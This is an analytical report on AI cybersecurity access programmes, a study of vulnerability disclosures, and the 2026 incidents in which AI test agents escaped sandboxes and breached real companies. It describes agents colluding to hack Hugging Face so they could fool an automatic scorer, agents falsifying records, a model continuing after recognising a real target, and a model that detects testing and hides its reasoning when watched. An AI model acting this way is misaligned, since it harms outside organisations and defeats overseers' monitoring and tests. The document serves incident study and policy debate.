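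### Identity checks instead of invitations

OpenAI chose defenders differently from Anthropic. On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model that refuses fewer security requests. It offered access through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme it had started in February. Applicants prove who they are, and those who pass stricter checks get more powerful abilities, according to IDM's *Glasswing ANZ Shut Out, But OpenAI Opens a Door*. OpenAI hoped to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

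Its approach could reach people whom Anthropic's invitations missed. In Mosk's data, individual researchers found about 53% of all published vulnerabilities and software makers' own teams found only 4%, although the finder is unknown for 27%. Independent researchers had no access to Mythos Preview. But an identity check doesn't show what someone will do with the model, and thousands of users are harder to supervise than 50 organisations.

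The two companies' programmes have since become more alike. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, the public version refused advanced cyber requests. OpenAI announced at launch that it would widen access and offer less restrictive safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. Anthropic was already taking applications for its own programme, and in October it replaced the single level of access with three. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, "Defense Access", while "Red Team Access" and "Specialized Access" are for organisations. Members of Project Glasswing move to the highest level without a new review for the current models.

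Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also says the company may turn an organisation down if, for example, it cannot confirm the organisation's identity or fears that someone could force the organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. It can also narrow or withdraw access later.

Anthropic also found a way to share a model's benefits without giving people direct access to it. In August it began running Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, inside a product that scans a customer's code. The customer receives a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot instruct the model to do anything else. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access because a malicious user has little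 opportunity to steer the model. It is also less flexible, since a defender can't ask the follow-up questions that an investigation may need. In November the company released Mythos 5.2, which it says is better at finding vulnerabilities and less likely to break out of a restricted test environment (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

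### How Mosk measured the head start

Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, tested whether early access helped defenders. He collected all 176,384 vulnerabilities with a CVE number published between January 2024 and October 2026, and added 720 that appeared only in China's national database.

He used a difference-in-differences design, which takes the change among firms with access to Mythos Preview and subtracts the change among firms without access over the same period. If he had compared only the partners before and after April, he might have credited the model with a rise that was happening everywhere. The design gives the effect of access if the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same proportional rate.

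He used Chinese firms as his main comparison because Anthropic had barred companies under Chinese control from all its models since September 2025. None could join Project Glasswing at any stage, whereas a European or American firm might have been among the unnamed organisations that joined in June. Chinese technology firms also make many of the same kinds of product, such as phones, operating systems and network equipment.

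The main analysis covers 13 partners, the original twelve and IBM, which joined in May. It compares them with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026, using this equation:

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

N is the number of vulnerabilities a firm disclosed in a month. Access is 1 for a partner from the month it officially received the model, and 0 otherwise. The firm effect removes lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft having far more software than most Chinese companies. The month effect removes anything that changed disclosures across all firms at once. Adding 1 to N keeps months with no disclosures in the equation, since zero has no logarithm.

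Mosk estimated β at 0.784, which means that disclosures by firms with access rose about 120% relative to Chinese firms (e^0.784 ≈ 2.2). Before the launch, these firms each averaged 29 disclosures a month, and the estimate implies about 36 more.

Disclosures of high-impact vulnerabilities, which can do more damage than the median one, rose about 150%, so the additional flaws were not mostly trivial. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm rose about as much as disclosures of those that a crash can reveal. The number of disclosures that had waited more than 90 days did not change, which suggests the partners were not simply clearing out old reports. Their own security teams went from finding about four published flaws per firm a month to 32.

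### Checks on the result

Mosk repeated the analysis with different comparisons and controls. The table converts his estimates into percentages.

| Version of the analysis | Estimated change in disclosures |
|---|---|
| Main comparison with 267 Chinese firms | +120% |
| Only the 27 largest or best-known Chinese technology firms | +90% |
| Leaving out Anthropic | +137% |
| Allowing partners their own upward trend since 2024 | +99% |
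| Allowing for access to Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6 | +63% |
| Comparison with 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May 2026 only | +40% |
| Pretending that the launch happened a year earlier | −3% |

The imaginary launch a year earlier is a useful check, because a method prone to false rises would probably have shown one there too.

The lower estimates deserve more attention than the headline figure of 120%. Chinese firms could not use any of Anthropic's models, so part of the gap may reflect the partners' access to Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. Allowing for that model roughly halves the estimated effect of Mythos Preview. The comparison with large non-Chinese firms gives only 40%, a result that is borderline statistically significant. But that comparison has to stop in May, before those firms might have gained access. The rise relative to Chinese firms was also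 much smaller in the first two months than later, so the shorter period probably explains much of the difference between the 40% and 120% estimates.

A change in Chinese policy could also have distorted the result. Chinese companies must report vulnerabilities to a government ministry within two days, and the law limits what they may share abroad. If officials had tightened these rules in April 2026, Chinese disclosures would have fallen and the partners' rise would have looked larger than it was. Mosk found no sign of this. The number of vulnerabilities that Chinese companies published themselves rose from 46 to 62 a month, and the number of independent researchers credited with finding flaws in Chinese products also rose.

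Anthropic chose the partners because they were large and important, and such companies may have been about to increase their searches for flaws anyway. This is the hardest problem to correct for. The evidence is strong that disclosures rose with access, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

### What attackers and outside researchers did

Mosk found no evidence that publishing twice as many vulnerabilities helped attackers. Before the launch, attackers had exploited 1.4% of the partners' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by about two-thirds relative to Chinese firms. The number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change measurably relative to large non-Chinese firms.

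The falling share does not necessarily mean fewer attacks. Suppose a company publishes 100 flaws and attackers use two of them. If it then publishes 250 and attackers still use two, the share drops from 2% to 0.8%, although nobody has prevented an attack. Mosk interprets his data in much the same way: attackers were not using most of the additional flaws, so these lowered the share without reducing the number of attacks.

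He calls even the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established", because exploitation is rare and only 13 firms had access. Over three months, the fall relative to Chinese firms was smaller and might have been due to chance. The data rule out a doubling in the number of exploited flaws, but not a moderate rise or fall.

Early access might still prevent later attacks. By the time of the launch, attackers had probably already developed many of the zero-days they used that summer, so removing other flaws would not have stopped them. The partners also cannot find every flaw. According to Help Net Security, Google reported in November that suspected Chinese spies had been exploiting a flaw in a product made by Broadcom, one of the launch partners, for more than two months before Broadcom released a fix.

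Outside researchers now had to compete with companies that could search their own code much faster. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who were credited in 2024 with finding at least one vulnerability. Compared with researchers who had never worked on the partners' software, those who had worked only on that software later reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in the software of other non-Chinese companies. Both groups were equally likely to stay active. Companies outside the programme may therefore have benefited from it indirectly.

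This effect is small in absolute terms. Even the 981 researchers who had concentrated on the partners' code each reported only about one fewer flaw there every two years, and the decline may have begun before the launch. Outside reports to the partners roughly tripled overall, so newcomers more than made up for the decline.

### Flaws that nobody has fixed

The partners seem to have kept up with the extra repairs. Mosk checked this using records from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software companies and publishes them once a fix is out. The partners took no longer than before to fix these flaws, and he could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The organisations that package the free operating system Linux for users still took a median of one day to pass on fixes for the partners' published flaws.

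These measurements leave out flaws that no one has yet fixed or published. The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 additional disclosures a month across all 13. Anthropic acknowledged in June that finding vulnerabilities had become much faster than checking and repairing them.

The backlog looks worst for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Patrick Garrity examined Anthropic's public records in the security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic reported 37,966 findings by 2 November but had listed only 7,349 in its public register. Of those listed, 1,654 were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419. The register marked 217 as fixed.

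The register appears to cover what Anthropic found, not everything the partners found in their own products, so Garrity's numbers do not contradict Mosk's. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a far higher total, at least 129,000 flaws verified through the project, which probably includes the partners' work. A large company can assign hundreds of engineers when many reports arrive at once, but a volunteer project may have nobody available.

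Anthropic said in October that it could not check its findings fast enough. It had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who agreed to receive them, and it released a tool that lets maintainers scan and sort their own code. This speeds up disclosure by shifting the checking to maintainers, who have the least time for it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic, concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities, and confirmed six as low in severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

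Money can help with some of the repair work. In August Anthropic set up a fund with $35 million in credits for organisations that repair open-source software. AI can also write patches, but someone still has to check that they work and do not break anything else. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, now lets some customers install AI-written patches before its engineers finish testing them. Those customers get protection sooner but accept a higher risk of faults.

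Even a good patch protects only the people who install it, and Mosk could not observe who did. Patches can also take time to reach users, as happened with a serious Linux flaw that an Anthropic employee reported. The main developers fixed it in mid-October, but updates for Ubuntu and Red Hat, two major versions of Linux, were still in preparation on 31 October, according to Hackaday. One researcher counted about 2.1 million servers that might be exposed and had already seen traffic that seemed to come from people searching for them.

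### Who should decide who gets protection?

Anthropic decided largely on its own who would receive Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying the company for access. Several partners sell security products, so early access may also have helped them against competitors. Organisations that Anthropic left out had no independent body to appeal to.

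In Anthropic's defence, no public agency had a procedure for making the choice, and creating one would have used up much of the head start. Starting with the makers of the most widely used software was also a sensible way to protect many people quickly. These are reasons for a company to act in an emergency, but they become less convincing as the arrangement continues. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the work. By November it was still running the programme, although it and the American government now jointly reviewed organisations applying for the highest level.

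The government's intervention in June shows that public control can also be arbitrary. On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected users and Fable 5, a version that blocks most cyber work, to everyone. Three days later the government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. To comply, Anthropic had to switch off both models for all customers.

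Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It argued that the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic has an interest in that account, but the government published no evidence to check it against.

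On 26 June the government allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). It lifted the remaining restrictions four days later. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to approved partners. The restrictions were an extraordinary intervention by Kapoor and Narayanan's test, because they bypassed normal lawmaking and burdened millions of users who had done nothing wrong. Anthropic said it would accept a government power to block unsafe releases if a law set out a fair and transparent process.

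### Countries outside the programme

No Australian or New Zealand organisation was among the partners Anthropic named in April. IDM reported that all of the roughly 50 participants were American, but nobody outside the programme could confirm this because Anthropic had not named most of them. CX Today says that some British financial institutions were reportedly frustrated at being left out, and that Japanese banks were reportedly among those added in June. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), citing the Financial Times, says that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access then.

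The exclusion did less harm than the list of partners suggests. A hospital in Sydney that uses Windows benefits when Microsoft finds and fixes a flaw, provided the hospital installs the update. It doesn't get that benefit for software made by an Australian company, and its security staff cannot use the model to examine their own network. A country with no partners of its own is therefore protected in the products it imports from partners elsewhere, but has to wait for everything else.

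The gap is wider for China and Russia, whose companies Anthropic excludes altogether. People in many countries use Chinese routers and cameras, which criminals can take over and use to attack others, so the exclusion could harm people outside China, even though American officials might consider it an advantage. Mosk compares the restriction to an export control imposed by a private company. He warns that a country's security may come to depend on whether foreign AI companies will sell to it.

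### How quickly rivals caught up

Withholding Mythos Preview may have achieved little if rivals reached the same capability within weeks. OpenAI came fairly close, but did not catch up, with GPT-5.5, which it released on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. In an American government test that scores models on the share of attack goals they achieve on software flaws in a controlled setting, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7. In an academic test with 898 real vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and GPT-5.5 on 120.

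The public could use GPT-5.5, but with restrictions on dangerous cyber work, so protection depended on those restrictions as well as on Anthropic's decision. Open-weight models were further behind. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, scored 21.4 on the government test. If the British institute's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag held for a model as strong as Mythos Preview, open-weight models would match it between August and November.

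By October OpenAI could search for flaws on a similar scale to Anthropic. Hackaday reports that the company used an unreleased model to examine the core of Linux, and for about $1.2 million found 2,300 possible flaws and reproduced 1,700 of them. During the ten-day search, other people patched more than 100 further flaws of the same general kind. With so many groups searching the same code, a company can no longer safely assume that an undisclosed flaw will stay secret for 90 days.

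When rivals move quickly, early access does less to keep attackers from getting such a tool, but defenders need one more urgently. The partners had little time and could not use all of it. At the rate Mosk estimated, they published about 2,800 additional vulnerabilities in the six months after the launch, fewer than a third of the serious flaws they had already found by late May.

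## The AI agent incidents of 2026, and who was told when

Before a company can decide who should have a model that is good at hacking, it has to measure that ability. AI companies do this by giving agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) practice targets in a sealed-off computer environment. They usually switch off some safeguards first. In 2026, agents from several companies got out of such tests and broke into the systems of real organisations. None of these companies reported any injuries. Their competitors were running similar tests, so a prompt warning from one company could have helped the others.

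The most serious case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on 898 hacking exercises, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents stuck on these exercises looked for help elsewhere. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers and obtained passwords, source code and some private data.

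Anthropic's first three cases began with a misunderstanding. The company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that its Claude models were told they had no internet access, but an environment run by the testing firm Irregular was still connected. Claude mostly assumed the real companies it found were part of the exercise. In one case it reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, malicious software it had published ran on 15 outside systems.

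Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, also during a test that Irregular ran. Meta disclosed its own case on 5 August. An incident on 18 June involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September. In October, an agent that an independent security researcher was testing took customer records from WorkOS, an American software company.

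### The delays

A dash in the table marks a date that is not established.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When those affected knew | When the public knew | Who disclosed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's first three | From April | 24 July | 27 July (two of three) | 30 July | Anthropic |
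| Google | May | End of July | By 18 September | 18 September | The press |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | – | 10 September | – | – |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| Meta | – | – | – | 5 August | Meta |
| WorkOS | 25–30 October | – | 30 October | 2 November | WorkOS |

The total delay is the time a developer takes to discover what its agent did plus the time it then takes to tell the public. The ranges below allow for dates known only to the month, with the end of July taken as 31 July.

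| Case | Event to discovery | Discovery to the developer's public account | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 9 days | 1 day | 10 days |
| Anthropic's first three (earliest) | 85–114 days | 6 days | 91–120 days |
| Google | 61–91 days | 49 days | 110–140 days |
| Anthropic's fourth case | 182–242 days | 9–39 days | 221–251 days |

The Australian government did not hear about the Medicare incident for 84 days. Such a delay is not unusual. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports on a list of 59 incidents compiled by Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security products. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to public disclosure was 70 days, and only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause. The list covers only incidents that became public, so it does not reveal how many companies said nothing.

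In each case in the second table, the incident took longer to discover than to disclose. A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident would have made Google disclose sooner, but it would have done little to shorten the months before Anthropic knew about the incidents. The organisations that Claude entered could not have raised the alarm either, since the two that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing.

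### How one disclosure led to the next

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the intruder was an autonomous AI system and that the company had told law enforcement. Staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but used an open-weight Chinese model instead after the commercial models' safeguards blocked their requests.

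OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert pointed OpenAI to odd activity on its own network. On 20 July the two companies compared findings and realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the breach on 21 July.

Other developers quickly used that information. Anthropic started searching its own test records on 23 July and found its three cases the following day. It told Irregular on 27 July, and within days Irregular told Google about the intrusions in May. One victim's announcement had therefore exposed incidents at two other AI companies in about two weeks, which is good evidence that sharing such information works. If anyone had noticed and reported Gemini's behaviour in May, Irregular's other clients could have checked their tests two months sooner.

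Google publicly confirmed that Gemini had breached three real companies during a May security test only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). It argued that the incidents did not warrant disclosure because they had caused no harm, and compared them to a bug bounty programme. Google had told the three companies and federal authorities, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*, and it says that Gemini stopped each time it identified the target as real.

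The comparison with a bug bounty is weak, because a company that runs one has invited people to look for flaws. Jack Cable, who runs an AI security start-up, objected that models were going out of bounds and carrying out actual cyberattacks. Google's better argument is that the people directly affected knew. But other developers could have learned from how Gemini stopped, especially since Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had carried on after identifying its target as real.

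### Warnings inside OpenAI

People within a single company also failed to share information. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes several warning signs before the breach. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others it was supposed to be isolated from, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to the hacking exercises. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the exercises.

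In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI's security team repaired it, and the tests resumed on 7 July, the day before agents got back onto the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders handling the outage did not know about the agents' messages or understand their significance. OpenAI had some evidence of the problem by 26 May, 55 days before it linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident.

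During the same episode, OpenAI found a flaw in another company's software and reported it to the maker on 6 July, a day after opening its investigation. Its engineers had a well-known procedure for reporting software flaws, which usually gives the maker 90 days to fix them, but no comparable routine for reporting strange behavior by agents, even to their own managers.

### What the outside reports added

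OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents their findings and was published on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Two of the researchers work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, received more than a thousand unredacted records of agents' work, and took no payment.

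Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could fool it into passing them on impossible tasks. This corrected OpenAI's explanation in July that the agents wanted the answers to the exercises. Agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help their "peers".

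Taking impossible exercises out of the test might have removed the agents' main motive, which hiding the answers more securely would not have done. OpenAI gave a similar explanation in its August account and said that Wijk and colleagues' work had informed its analysis.

The outside investigation could not check the dates this section relies on most. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. This excluded the warnings in May and the company's response to them, which the public knows about only because OpenAI chose to describe them, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the researchers' report, although they say that any removal important to their conclusions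 is noted in the text.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* called these terms extremely restrictive. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, and thought legislation should require this for serious incidents if companies would not volunteer. METR has asked for less. It wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

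Anthropic's fourth case is a good argument for outside review. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered an outside system in January, but Anthropic missed the case when it searched about 141,000 test records in July. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company later searched 481 million records and found no further cases. When Anthropic published its first three cases, it was already discussing a review in which METR would see all the records.

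### What the developers changed

Besides pausing some training, OpenAI expanded the automatic monitoring of its agents' reasoning. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. If staff cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that this system would have brought in its security team more than a day before the breach, but that assumes staff would have reacted differently from those who let the tests continue in June.

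OpenAI is also writing down who may stop an experiment and who must tell outsiders. On 16 September it published a framework for reporting incidents and six previously undisclosed examples of misbehaviour. Anthropic promised to monitor its tests continuously and check its contractors more carefully. Google worked with Irregular to change its testing, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.

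These measures would not have prevented the WorkOS breach, because the agent's operator was not an AI company. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) says that the operator, a researcher, was testing an AI hacking tool called ARTEX when the tool left its isolated environment. WorkOS noticed five days after the first intrusion, told the public three days later, and gave the cause on 6 November, after the researcher came forward. If the researcher had stayed silent, WorkOS might still think that a criminal was responsible. The researcher claimed to have deleted the data. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that WorkOS and an outside firm checked the researcher's technical evidence and confirmed that the tool caused the breach.

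### Reporting duties

Two laws already required the largest AI developers to report some incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives a developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

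The definition leaves out most of what happened in 2026. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law reserves that term for dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it.

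The Hugging Face breach might meet that last condition. The exercises tested hacking, not deception, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records they examined. But the falsifications were meant to fool an automatic scorer, and a lawyer could argue that this did not count as deceiving OpenAI. The Anthropic and Google cases probably fall outside the law, since the models mostly treated their actions as part of the assigned exercise. SB 53 keeps the reports confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether any company filed one. California's first anonymised summary is due in 2027.

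The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign, allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If the code applied to the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's first report was due by 25 July. It is less clear how the duty applies to the unreleased research model that did most of the damage. The European Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August, and the AI Office does not have to publish the reports it receives.

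Ordinary data protection law has a clearer record of use. Under European rules, an organisation that loses personal data generally has 72 hours after learning of the breach to tell its national regulator. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes such a report to the Spanish data protection agency, in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a weakness and reached personal data. But the duty to report falls on the organisation that held the data, which may not know which model was responsible or why.

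The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents that does not depend on a duty to report. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) gives an AI-written summary of Anthropic's cases. The monitor is useful as an index, but this entry appeared after Anthropic had told the public, and a developer with an unpublished near miss needs another place to report it.

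### The aviation model

American aviation once had the same problem. In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. About six weeks later, on 1 December, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

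The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have sent it more than two million accounts of dangerous situations. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, warn the industry about urgent hazards, and put the reports in a database that anyone can search.

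People who file reports also get limited immunity. If a pilot breaks a rule by mistake and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA may still record the violation but will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. The NTSB investigates accidents separately and has legal powers to obtain evidence.

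AI incident reports have no neutral recipient of this kind. California's emergency office and the EU's AI Office belong to governments that can penalise the companies reporting to them. METR is independent of the developers but sees only what they agree to show it. Confidentiality would also be harder to maintain than in aviation. Hundreds of thousands of people work in aviation, so a report with the names removed is hard to trace, but only a handful of companies could have lost control of 1,200 agents at once, and their competitors would soon guess which one.

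A pilot also usually knows when something has gone wrong. Anthropic's staff did not learn of their January incident until August, so they could not have reported it sooner. Unlike aviation's voluntary reporting system, an AI version would need developers to search their records regularly.

### Whether to grant immunity

Immunity would be most useful for near misses that no law requires anyone to report. When an engineer sees an agent probing a forbidden system and stops it in time, other companies can learn from the incident without anyone having been harmed. But the company may keep quiet for fear of a lawsuit, and the engineer for fear of being blamed.

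The events of 2026 only partly support this argument. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed serious incidents without a promise of immunity. Google kept quiet even though it said its model had behaved well. If Google was mainly worried about its reputation, confidentiality would have helped more than protection from fines. The FAA's offer also works because the agency has a penalty it can waive. AI engineers need no licence, and the laws on incident reporting punish companies for failing to report, so a regulator has little to offer in return for disclosure.

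A stronger objection to protecting companies after a break-in is that immunity from lawsuits could leave the victim to pay for repairs. Hugging Face, for example, had to rebuild servers and replace its credentials because of OpenAI's test. The aviation system protects individuals from a regulator's penalties but still lets injured passengers sue.

A reasonable version for AI would protect the report but leave the company liable for accidents. It would also protect employees who report promptly and in good faith, and require companies to tell victims directly. This would probably have encouraged the team that saw the warning signs at OpenAI in May to report them outside the company. It would also have given Google less reason to stay silent about what Gemini did, but only if the recipient of the report could have left Google's name out of any warning it issued.

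## Slowing AI development and writing the first laws, 2026

Incident reports are useful only if companies have time to act on them before the next model arrives. By mid-2026 many people in the AI industry feared they were running out of time, because their companies were using AI for more and more of the research that produces new models. If a model could design a better successor without human help, and the successor could do the same, AI might improve faster than anyone could test it. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. In the second half of the year, employees and heads of the leading companies proposed several ways to slow AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed some of their work.

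### The employees' letter

In July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Eventually 1,386 people signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. They warned that automated research might speed up AI development until people could no longer understand or control the results. They also thought competition made it very hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

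The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to back international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that this allowed people to sign even if they disagreed about how great the danger was or whether it was time to act. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Like radical optionality, it sought the ability to act later, so it placed no immediate burden on the companies. The letter named no agency to do the work and set no deadline.

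Some of them wanted more. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped companies would start designing the tools before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, wrote that the plan would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI was the first to slow down. In August it delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th, after finding that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was extremely good at hacking. It used the time to tighten security and run more tests. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Astra also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was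 reading it. OpenAI released Astra even though the testers had told the company they could not tell whether it was safe.

On 6 September Pachocki called for "extreme caution" and said he expected AI companies to slow down voluntarily (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI*, 2026). Later that month OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. TechCrunch linked the pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task.

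The company said afterwards that the September pause had hurt its competitive position, and that it did not know whether other developers were keeping to similar standards. This matters because, as Rodriguez notes, OpenAI gave itself permission in 2025 to relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. A company with such a rule may pause for a few weeks but is unlikely to stay behind its competitors for long.

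### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. His second was that the Hugging Face break-in had shown him what a large group of agents could do when they pursued a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group could take control of computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

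Amodei saw little point in the pause that others called for in 2023. The models of that time could not carry out long tasks or deceive anyone effectively, and he compared studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, researchers could learn a great deal from existing models. He thought that delaying critical levels of AI capability by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to work on alignment, which means making models behave as people intend.

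Amodei wanted every leading company to admit outside evaluators. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, without halting training. Democratic governments would then seek whatever cooperation they could get from authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also backed Amodei, according to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind connected the essay to his own proposal for an industry-wide body to test the most advanced models before release.

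### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company, where they can watch a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to the staff, whereas most outside evaluators receive a model and test it. Amodei considers embedded evaluators essential because rivals will not trust a promise to slow down unless someone can check it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims. He bases the idea on banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.

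Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic admitted in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody had set standards for what these evaluators should see or how they should report, and that there was no settled way to pay for them.

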